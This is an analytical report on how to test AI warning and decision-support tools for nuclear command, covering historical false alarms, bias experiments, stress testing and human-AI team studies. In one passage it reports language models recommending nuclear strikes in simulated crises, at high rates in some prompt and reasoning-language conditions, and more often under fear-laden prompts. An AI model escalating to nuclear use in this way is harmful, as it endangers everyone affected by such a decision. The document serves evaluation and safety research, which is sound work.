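Real false alarms are a good source of scenarios because they are hard to dismiss as far-fetched. On 5 October 1960, a new American warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the system reported a missile attack. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. The moon's echo takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar had sent more pulses, so the computer could match the echo to a later pulse and place the object thousands of miles away instead of 240,000.

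The moon would be a poor choice today, since any developer will have thought of it. Testers should keep the structure of the incident, in which something absent from the training data produces a strong, genuine signal. They might use a new commercial rocket or a cluster of satellites burning up on re-entry. The correct answer is "unknown", so testers should first check whether the tool can give it. A classifier with three labels and no "unknown" has to choose one of the three, perhaps with a high score. Testers then see whether the crew examines the track itself and notices, for instance, that it leads to no plausible point of impact.

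By the usual account, officers who received an alarm in 1960 were somewhat reassured that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Testers could give that kind of information to half the crews and withhold it from the rest. If only the informed crews reject the alarm, the others have no reliable way of recognising an unfamiliar signal.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 suits a test of conflicting sources and confident wrong advice. Sunlight reflected from high clouds misled a warning satellite, and the system reported, with high confidence, one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. Testers could turn this into four scenarios that begin with the same confident alert:

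| What the crew sees after the alert | What is happening | Correct first report |
|---|---|---|
| Radar covers the area and finds nothing | Reflected sunlight | Probable false alarm |
| Radar can't see the missiles yet | Reflected sunlight | Unconfirmed, awaiting radar |
| Radar is out of service | Five real missiles | Unconfirmed, no second source |
| Radar confirms five objects | Five real missiles | Confirmed launch |

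A crew that rejects all four alerts is probably applying the lesson of Petrov's false alarm too broadly. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, but this reasoning would have failed if five missiles had been launched by accident or in a small strike meant to kill the country's leaders. The second and third scenarios test whether the crew understands that the lack of a radar detection is not evidence against a launch when the missiles are outside the radar's coverage.

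Testers can isolate the effect of the tool's confidence by showing crews the same wrong label and changing only its confidence score. If crews catch seven in ten errors when the score is 62 percent but two in ten when it is 98 percent, the displayed score is influencing them more than the sensor data. Correct labels should also appear with both scores, or crews will learn to distrust high scores.

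False inputs simulate an enemy trying to deceive the sensors or the software. Testers can insert a false track into the simulated feed that conflicts with another source in a way a careful crew could notice. They don't need to reproduce a real method of attack, which would be dangerous to write down. A good response includes both rejecting the track and reporting the suspected deception. Other sessions need scenarios in which the attack is real but the data are messy, because a crew that has just been briefed on deception may suspect it everywhere.

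### Tired, distracted and hurried crews

Fatigue, distraction and haste can make any of these scenarios harder. The Federation of American Scientists memo on nuclear command recommends such conditions but reports no trials. One design would have each crew complete one set of scenarios when rested and an equally difficult set at the end of a third night shift. Half the crews would do the night-shift set first. Both sets should include cases without the tool. If tired crews judge tracks without the tool almost as well as when rested, but catch only half as many of the tool's errors, they are relying on the tool because they are tired. A decline in both would point to fatigue alone.

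The effect of haste is hard to isolate because, in a real launch, a crew that must report after one minute instead of three has less evidence as well as less time to think. The radar, for example, may not have detected anything yet. To measure the effect of haste alone, testers should show two groups the same evidence and give one group less time to consider it. To test the effect of distraction, they could have a supervisor telephone for an update just as the second sensor begins to contradict the first.

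Users under pressure can also word their prompts in ways that change the software's advice. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some versions of their escalation scenarios stating that the country's survival was in danger and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. A frightened officer might type something similar into a planning tool and receive more aggressive options. A test in which calm staff enter carefully worded questions would miss this effect.

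### Finding the source of a bias

Once a bias shows up, testers can look for its source by changing one thing at a time and restoring it before they change the next. For the invented warning tool, the 40 pairs might come out like this:

| | Only State A's track threatening | Only State B's track threatening |
|---|---|---|
| Tool as delivered | 14 | 4 |
| Tool retrained on balanced data | 6 | 5 |
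| Original tool with a higher threshold | 9 | 3 |
| Crew without the tool | 5 | 4 |
| Crew with the tool as delivered | 12 | 4 |

Engineers change the data first. Perhaps most of the training examples from State A were missile tests and most of those from State B were satellite launches, so the classifier learned to use the state's name as a clue. The engineers retrain it with the same mix from each state and change nothing else. They should do this several times, because two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different models. If the imbalance nearly disappears, as it does here, the data are probably the main cause. The drawback is that if the original mix was accurate, balancing the data also removes a real difference between the states.

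Next, the engineers restore the original data and change the objective or the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the imbalance from 14 versus 4 to 9 versus 3, but this may only mean that the tool calls fewer tracks threatening. Testers should therefore look at the scores behind the labels. If State A's tracks still score ten points higher than identical tracks from State B, the bias remains and will show up in the labels again when somebody lowers the threshold. If changing the objective removes the gap in the scores, perhaps because the old one penalised missed launches by State A more heavily, the bias came from the algorithm.

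The last step is to hide the tool's advice from the operators. In the example, crews treat the two states almost equally without the advice and much less equally with it, so they are passing on the tool's bias. If they had treated the states just as unequally without the advice, a better tool might not have helped much.

Blanchard and Bruun list bias in society as one source of bias, alongside data processing, algorithm development and use. It is the hardest of these to isolate by experiment. If all of a country's analysts suspect State A, their suspicion will affect the labels in the balanced dataset, the unaided crew's judgements and perhaps the testers' answer key. Outside reviewers could check some of the labels, but secrecy would limit whom a warning service could ask.

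With only forty pairs, the fall from 14–4 to 6–5 could still be partly luck, so testers should repeat the most promising comparison on a larger set of fresh pairs. Changing one thing at a time can also miss causes that work together. For example, balanced data might help only when the threshold is low. To find out, testers have to try all four combinations of old and new data with old and new thresholds.

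Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used this four-way design to separate two possible causes. The study asked language models to advise a fictional nuclear-armed country on whether to strike an opponent that couldn't retaliate. Several models launched less often when the prompt was in Japanese. The cause might have been the language of the question or the language in which the model reasoned, so Touchent varied them separately for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a scenario where the country was already winning:

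| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese prompt | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of reasoning had the larger effect. The experiment also shows how easily testers could choose the wrong baseline. With the English prompt and no instruction about how to reason, the model launched in 40 percent of runs. Telling it to reason in English raised the rate to 93 percent, while the rate for Japanese reasoning was 37 percent. The fair comparison is between 93 and 37 percent, because the model was told how to reason in both cases. Comparing 37 percent with 40 percent would make the language of reasoning appear to have no effect. Similarly, if a warning crew gets an extra briefing along with its new display, testers should give the same briefing to the crew with the old display.

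### Letting an algorithm look for failures

People write scenarios about failures they can imagine. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm looks for failures they haven't imagined by steering a simulation towards failure, favouring the most likely paths. Engineers developed the method on the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a civil aviation system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision seems imminent. ACAS X resembles missile warning in some ways. Pilots have seconds to respond, real emergencies are rare, and too many false alerts make pilots stop trusting the system.

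Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the method. A simulator contains the system under test and everything around it that can vary, such as the other pilot's turns. At each step, the algorithm picks one of these variations, and the simulator works out how probable it was. A complete run then receives a score:

if it ends in failure: *R* + log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + …

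if it doesn't: −*d* + log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + …

*R* is a fixed reward for finding a failure, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of each step. The miss distance, *d*, is how close the aircraft came to each other. Closer misses score better, which helps the algorithm work towards a failure it hasn't yet found. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the likeliest scores highest. A failure that needs one event with a probability of 1 in 100 scores higher than one that needs three independent events of 1 in 10 each, a combined probability of 1 in 1,000. The algorithm tries thousands of runs and returns most often to the early steps that have led to good scores.

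Lee and colleagues applied this search to prototypes of ACAS X. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. The researchers started from situations that were likely to lead to trouble and then searched for the worst outcomes, so these figures are not accident rates. In some of the encounters with three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they closed on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it, which suggests the search was finding real problems.

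The researchers also ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side, and rewarded the algorithm for finding cases where only one failed. In searches of 2,700 encounters each, it found 28 runs in which only the new system failed and 39 in which only the old one did. A generally safer system can still be worse in particular situations, which an overall average would hide.

For a missile-warning tool, the variations might be cloud, glare, sensor dropouts and delayed messages, and a failure might be a harmless event that the tool labels a missile with a score above 90 percent. It is hard to estimate the probabilities of such events. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) report in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the statistical models behind ACAS X drew on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Warning services have years of recordings of harmless events,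 so they could search reasonably well for the most likely false alarm. They have no recorded attacks, so a search for the most likely missed attack would depend on somebody's assumptions about the enemy. Katz and colleagues also point out that a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that there is none.

The simulated pilots in the search were also unrealistic. They always obeyed, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after a later one. Real pilots were less consistent in simulator trials of later versions of ACAS X for other aircraft. *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2020) tested sixteen drone pilots, who consistently met the five-second limit for first instructions but complied much less often when the system changed the heading it had told them to fly.

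*Assessing Helicopter Pilots' Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance* (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2023) tested six helicopter pilots in 60 encounters each, using two configurations of the collision avoidance system. In most conditions, the pilots did not fully comply with 10 to 18 percent of instructions. While hovering in one configuration, they failed to comply with 40 percent, because the system told them to descend when they were already close to the ground. Six pilots are too few for precise rates, and some of the noncompliance was probably sensible. A search that assumes pilots always comply would not have found this behavior.

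The developers of the airliner version also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, which revealed performance problems and let them collect pilots' opinions of the alerts. Airline pilots later used the system on ordinary flights for nine months, and the developers had to adjust its alerts again.

Testers of a warning tool could combine the two approaches. They would first run the search with a simulated crew that accepts every alert, then give the worst cases found to real crews, mixed with similar but harmless events so that the crews can't guess which are which. If the crews turn out to dismiss one alert in seven, or to stop believing a label that changes twice, the testers can build that behaviour into the simulated crew and search again. The second search can find failures that require both a faulty output and a predictable human response to it.

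## What experiments with human participants have found

In the published study closest to a nuclear decision, workshop participants played through the same fictional crisis three times. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026), written for the European Leadership Network, describes the workshop. The participants came from the network's group for younger members and included strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers from Britain, the EU, North America and Australia. They worked in groups on a prototype simulation of a government in a nuclear crisis, with partial satellite images, intercepted messages of uncertain origin and unclear signals from the adversary.

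### A nuclear crisis played three times

In the first round, groups had only diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussions. The organisers then added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. In the final round, they kept all of these and added AI-based warnings, which flagged points where bias might enter a decision before the group discussed it. The warnings did not recommend actions.

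When the AI's output matched what a group expected, participants treated it as reassurance, and one said it "confirmed what we were already thinking". When the output contradicted the group, they were more likely to set it aside than to explore it. Few groups identified moments when users would stop to ask what the model assumed or how they would notice an error in its logic. Participants also said that graphs and sliders made the output look credible even when they couldn't see the reasoning behind it.

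Selective trust is not always a mistake, because somebody with good evidence for a belief should be wary of a source that contradicts it. Suppose a group has good reason to think there is an 80 percent chance that an alarm is false, and its tool is right 80 percent of the time. If the tool also labels the alarm false, the group's estimate should rise to

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

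If the tool labels it a real attack, the estimate should fall to

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.50

The group's confidence should therefore fall by 30 points when the tool's output contradicts its judgment and rise by 14 when the output matches it. A group that becomes more confident after a match but stays at 80 percent after a contradiction is making an error. Testers could detect this error by deciding at random whether the output matches the group's judgment and comparing the group's estimates before and after it sees the output, but Pogrebna and Paul publish no such estimates.

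Every group played the rounds in the same order, so participants' practice and fatigue changed along with the technology. If groups escalated less in the final round, the warnings might have helped, or the participants might have been familiar with the crisis by then. Shuffling the rounds would only partly solve this, because a group that has seen the warnings will remember them when it plays without them. A better design would have some groups play three times without seeing a warning. The organisers also introduced misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption together, so it is impossible to tell which of them affected a decision.

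Pogrebna and Paul don't report the number of participants or the results of each round, so readers can't check whether the warnings made any difference. The number of groups matters more than the number of people because members of a group influence one another and decide together, so fifty people in ten groups make only ten decisions per round.

Much of the evidence consists of participants' opinions. According to the summary, trust "was shown to be highly selective", but the detailed account mixes what groups did with the tool and what participants thought real leaders would do with one. The organisers had also asked participants to look for bias, which usually leads people to find some. Several of the seven biases in the report came up in discussion before the simulation started. For example, many participants had already assumed that any conciliatory signal from the adversary would be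 a trick.

The workshop is more useful as a source of ideas for tests. Participants suggested that leaders might take more risks if a tool predicted a low probability of conflict. Testers of warning tools concentrate on false alarms and missed attacks, and could easily overlook how a reassuring prediction might make a later decision worse. Participants also noticed that their groups tended to give authority to whoever spoke confidently. Testers could show the tool's output to only one member of a group, vary how confidently that person speaks, and see whether the group's decision changes.

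### Air Force crews and AI battle plans

The US Air Force's DASH experiments involved serving operators but had no nuclear content. Software teams built tools for battle management (directing aircraft and other forces during a fight) in three two-week sprints in Las Vegas in 2025. In the second sprint, for example, developers watched crews work without software, built tools for them, and then compared crews working alone with crews using the tools.

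The figures for the first sprint are the Air Force's own claim, reported in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. Most of those for the second come from *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), published by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), but the time people took comes from Major General Robert Claude's interview with The War Zone. The figures for the third sprint come from the Air Force Test Center.

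| Sprint | Task | Time | Number of options | Usable options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Choose what to do about a target or other object | Seven times faster with software | No figure | No figure |
| Summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Software: under 10 seconds. People: about 16 minutes | Software: 30 times as many as people | Software about as accurate as people; 70% valid in one case |
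| September 2025 | Plan full courses of action | Software: under 1 minute. People: about 19 minutes | No figure | Best software: 97%. People: 48% |

The times for the second and third sprints measure how quickly software produces options and don't include the time an officer would need to choose one. In the second sprint, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 of every 300 would be wrong. An officer who spent ten seconds checking each of the 300 would need 50 minutes, three times as long as people took to devise their own options. The software would presumably rank its options so that the officer looked at only the top few, but the officer would then be relying on the ranking.

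Claude's own count for the same sprint was lower, at ten options from the software and three from people. His count may cover a single problem and the press release's the whole session. He also said that some of the software's options weren't viable. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. According to the press release, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, but operators didn't see recommendations from the changed algorithm.

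The 97 percent result from the third sprint may also not account for cloud. The simulation could not fully model weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as closed airfields, and the software may never have had the chance to repeat the infrared mistake. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, said his team observed no hallucinations, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out plans that are wrong only in bad weather.

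The Air Force has published little about how well people and software perform together. Its researchers collected data on workload and teamwork in the second sprint, but the official accounts don't include the number of operators, the criteria judges used to decide that an option was usable, or how often operators accepted a bad one. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third sprint, said she was sceptical of the tools at first but came to trust them, and that some of their plans were "about 80% solutions". Her account doesn't show whether she could spot the faults in those plans.

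In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools from the earlier sprints in a larger trial. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six. But the team had also had a week's practice, and the developers, who sat directly behind the operators, had been changing the tools based on their comments. Revising the tools this way is a sensible way to improve them, but it makes their effect hard to measure. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, also by Henley, describes another sprint, in which researchers compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' tools. That comparison is more informative, but the official account gives no performance figures.

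The nearest equivalent in nuclear command is preparing response options, which General Cotton wanted done in a couple of minutes. The sprints suggest that software could prepare conventional plans that quickly. They provide much less evidence about missile warning, where a crew may need to reject what its screen shows.

### Who follows wrong advice

Automation bias is easier to measure in a simple task with a known answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft with some features hidden and had 7 or 10 seconds for each.

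In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They decided at random whether its advice was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, changing an answer is not in itself automation bias, because the advice may be right, so it is more telling how often the changes corrected mistakes. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little AI background corrected a mistake in only about half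 of the changes that affected whether their answer was right, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of cases and the public in 9.0 percent.

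These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, since the number of cases matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, they estimated that cadets followed that advice about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. By either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow a wrong answer.

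Military training may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, although Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had made AI errors much more familiar. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey. The cadets were also better at the task, answering 77 percent correctly in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public. That is little better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

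Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected good advice in 44.4 percent of cases and the public in 45.1 percent. This result is doubtful because the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so rejecting good advice in 45 percent of all rounds would mean turning down roughly nine in ten correct answers. The researchers define following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed would seem to count as rejecting the advice. Many of the reported rejections are probably cases of agreement, so the figures are weak evidence that either group distrusted the AI.

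Counting advice from both AI and human analysts, the cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6 percent when told that it had not. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random for both descriptions, so the "tested" adviser was no more reliable. In real life it is reasonable to give more weight to a tested tool, but only if the tests covered the conditions in which people are using it. A warning crew might become less watchful after learning that its software has been certified.

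The task resembles one part of a warning operator's job, identifying an object from incomplete evidence in a few seconds. But the cadets' adviser was wrong about half the time, whereas a warning tool that officials chose to install would be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' low rate of these errors may therefore understate the rate for a crew that has come to rely on a good tool. The experiment also did not test for errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before seeing any advice.

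### Experts in a wargame and officials in a discussion

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame with more experienced participants, 214 national security experts in 48 teams, but none of them used an AI adviser. The teams advised an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed or injured Chinese militia members, and the teams had to plan what to do next.

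The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and also varied what they said about its crew's training. Neither had a detectable effect on the experts' choices, but China's response in the second move did. Experts may pay little attention to a stated accuracy figure when thinking about strategy, but the sample was too small to be sure. If the teams were split evenly, each comparison had 24 teams on either side, and even a real difference of 20 percentage points in how often teams chose an action would usually go undetected.

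Lamparth and colleagues also had three language models play the game, simulating teams of human players. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. The researchers wrote that the simulated team discussions had a "farcical harmony". Even telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome. These models are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because anyone who wants to replace a human crew with simulated people in a test should first compare the two on the same scenarios.

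*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament of simulated nuclear crises between newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The tournament had no human players, so it updates the evidence about models but does not show how officials would use them.

In spring 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, brought more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and members of civil society to Washington to work through a scenario about AI in NC3. The institute published the exercise that October as *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, and lists strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting among its subjects. It had also prepared a short technical primer for participants, defining the new kinds of AI under discussion.

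A discussion exercise like this can help testers decide what to test. An official might point out that a commander would need to know whether two sources came from the same satellite, or that nobody has settled who may overrule the software. Two officials might find that they interpret "probable launch" differently. Testers can turn each of these points into a requirement or a scenario. Discussions also involve senior people who would not be willing to work through 200 simulated tracks.

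Experiments that ask participants what they would do can't produce a hit rate, because participants don't have to find anything. An official who says she would ask for a second source may forget to when three people are calling her. To find out, testers would have to give her the same information during a timed exercise, leave out the second source and see whether she asks for it.

### Teams compared with the better of person and machine

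Single experiments can mislead, and most of those above did not compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that did. The tasks were mostly civilian, from diagnosing patients to spotting fake hotel reviews.

To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If *g* is 0.5, the average in one condition is half a standard deviation higher than in the other. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, applied the same measure to a larger and almost entirely different set of experiments, all with generative AI:

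| Performance of people with AI | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than alone, but the combination did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The newer software has not removed this loss. The comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because luck partly determines which of the two separate scores is higher. With 50 people in each condition, this would lower *g* by at most about 0.08, which is too little to explain the result.

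Which of the two is better alone makes a large difference. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One experiment from that analysis shows both patterns with the same interface:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
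| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely recognise a fake hotel review had little basis for deciding when the software was wrong. A missile classifier worth installing would probably be better than an unaided crew at recognising a rocket plume, so the crew could have the same difficulty judging when it was wrong. The crew might still be better than the classifier at recognising a faulty sensor or an event unlike anything in the training data, just as people were better than the AI at identifying birds.

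Both analyses use average scores, which could undervalue a warning crew because they give a careless override of a routine label about as much weight as the rejection of a false attack warning. A crew that made several small mistakes but prevented one catastrophe would score lower than its software. Results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts how a particular crew will perform.

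The 2026 analysis is larger, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, of which only 171 include the AI's performance alone. It excludes simple classifiers, so the 2024 results are more relevant to software that labels tracks, and the 2026 results to software that writes summaries. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Extraction errors could therefore affect the exact figures, but they are less likely to have produced the overall pattern, because it broadly agrees with the 2024 analysis.

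### What recurs, and where the results conflict

People in several of these studies tended to keep their first opinion. Workshop groups set aside output that contradicted them, and participants in the aircraft experiments usually kept their original answer. People who do this reject good advice as well as bad, so they could show little automation bias and still get a poor team score. The results of Kahn and colleagues' cadets look impressive partly because so much of the advice in their experiment was bad. With a tool that is right 95 percent of the time, people who kept their first opinion as often would lose much of the tool's benefit.

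The results conflict over whether claims about a system's quality affect its users. Cadets switched more often when the researchers described an adviser as well tested, while the young members of the public showed almost no difference. The experts in the wargame didn't visibly respond to the weapon's stated accuracy either. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this, since a cadet had to accept or reject a particular answer within moments, while the experts were writing rules for a weapon they would not operate themselves. If so, the same claim could strongly affect a warning crew but hardly affect the advisers who receive the crew's reports.

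The two meta-analyses also disagree about explanations. The 2024 analysis found that explaining the AI's output made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. Explanations from language models may be more helpful than those from older software, but the experiments also differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as something to investigate further. Both analyses offer tentative evidence that dividing a task between people and AI works better than having both make the whole decision. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments with a division fixed in advance, and the gain could have been due to chance. The 2026 analysis found a significant association, but a controlled trial would need to confirm it.

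Experience with AI seems to have opposite effects in different settings. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with the most AI background were the least likely to switch to the AI's answer. In the Air Force's third sprint, operators trusted the tools more as they used them. These findings are compatible if people with general knowledge of AI have learned about its failures, while people who work daily with one successful tool have learned that it works. A warning crew would have a lot of that daily experience. None of these studies had people spend months using a tool that was almost always right and then measured what they did when it was wrong.

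## What a limited number of trials can show

A tool that is almost always right may complete a trial of ordinary length without failing, and so may the crew using it. The true failure rate could still be well above zero, and the number of events in the trial largely determines how high it could be.

### The rule of three

If a crew fails on a proportion *p* of events, and the events are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually work out how large *p* could be before a clean record would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening:

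*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. Missed threats and false alarms need separate counts, so only the 100 threats in the earlier 200-event example count toward the miss rate. A crew that missed none of them could still have a miss rate of 3 percent.

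The limit is a pessimistic figure rather than a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a new contrast agent that radiologists have given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The rule gives a limit of 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Few radiologists would expect the new agent to be that dangerous. When Winkler and colleagues combined the clean record with a prior belief that the two agents were probably similar, the limit fell to 0.11 percent. Testers of a warning tool could make the same adjustment only if they had a similar earlier tool with a record they trusted.

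A clean record is also much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the difference for safety tests of AI models. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, and testers want to know whether its rate of harmful answers is *p* or half of *p*. If *p* is 1 percent, the clean result multiplies the odds of the lower rate by almost 14. If *p* is 0.1 percent, the factor is only 1.3, and at 0.001 percent it is 1.003, so the result barely helps testers distinguish between the two rates.

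### What the rule assumes

The rule of three holds if the trials are independent and representative of real use, the failure rate stays constant, and testers recognise every failure.

Trials with people are rarely independent. If ten crews judge 30 events each, testers have 300 results but only ten crews. If some crews misunderstand the display and fail on nearly every event, while the others never fail, 30 events per crew are hardly more informative than one. A trial with no failures then shows only that no more than about 26 percent of crews have the misunderstanding. Most real trials of this size provide as much information as somewhere between ten and 300 independent results. Testers can't tell where in that range a trial falls if it has no failures, because they can't examine how failures are distributed among crews.

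Software failures can cluster too. Salako and Zhao (2022) analyse this mathematically in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, using nuclear power plants and self-driving cars as examples. A car might make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change. In some of their scenarios, a record without failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. One possible explanation is that isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in runs, whereas a system with a clean record may not yet have encountered the conditions that cause them.

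A scenario-based stress test violates the assumption that trials are representative by design. Its trials also aren't independent, because many of the scenarios are variants of one another.

Passing 300 hard scenarios is weak evidence that a crew and tool will fail on fewer than 1 percent of easy ones. Engineers can infer that a bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 20, but software fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They consider stress testing more useful for debugging than for measuring reliability. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page for military testers, adds that machine learning lacks an underlying theory that would let them interpolate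 between test points or extrapolate beyond them.

A hard scenario can still provide strong evidence about a particular fault. Kaur describes a test that an unsafe system fails 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent. Passing it once shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. Testers would need about 4,400 routine prompts without a failure to get the same shift when the suspected failure rate is 0.1 percent. If they suspected that a warning tool mistook sunlit cloud for missiles, a few well-chosen scenarios could be more useful than months of ordinary events.

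### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

A commander who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real, and the tool's false-alarm rate alone doesn't settle that. Suppose the sensors pick up 1,000 harmless events a year, the tool raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of them, and the chance of an attack in any year is one in 1,000. The last figure is invented, and nobody can measure the true one. Even if the tool never misses an attack:

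false alarms per year = 1,000 × 0.001 = 1

real alarms per year = 0.001

chance that an alarm is real = 0.001 / (1 + 0.001) ≈ 1 in 1,000

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million for an alarm to be as likely to be real as false. By the rule of three, testers would need three million harmless events without a false alarm to support that figure, and the sensors would take 3,000 years to record that many.

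The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If the chance of an attack rose to 1 in 100 for one week of a crisis, and the tool's accuracy stayed the same, it would produce about 0.02 false alarms that week, and an alarm would have roughly a one in three chance of being real.

A cautiously high estimate of the false-alarm rate can make people underestimate the danger. The newborn daughter of one of the researchers, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. About one baby in 250,000 has the disorder she tested positive for. The chance that she had it was 1.8 percent using the rule-of-three limit as the false-alarm rate, and 100 percent using the observed rate of zero. Winkler and colleagues preferred an estimate that also drew on expert opinion about the test, which gave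 5.3 percent. A commander who assumes the worst about a tool's false-alarm rate will similarly give too little weight to a real warning, so testers should report a range of estimates for that rate.

### Why a human check does not multiply the error rates

Operators check the tool's alarms before passing them on. If they pass on 10 percent of its false alarms, the rate falls from one a year to one every ten years. But the 10 percent has to be measured on events the tool got wrong, and those may be unusually hard for people too.

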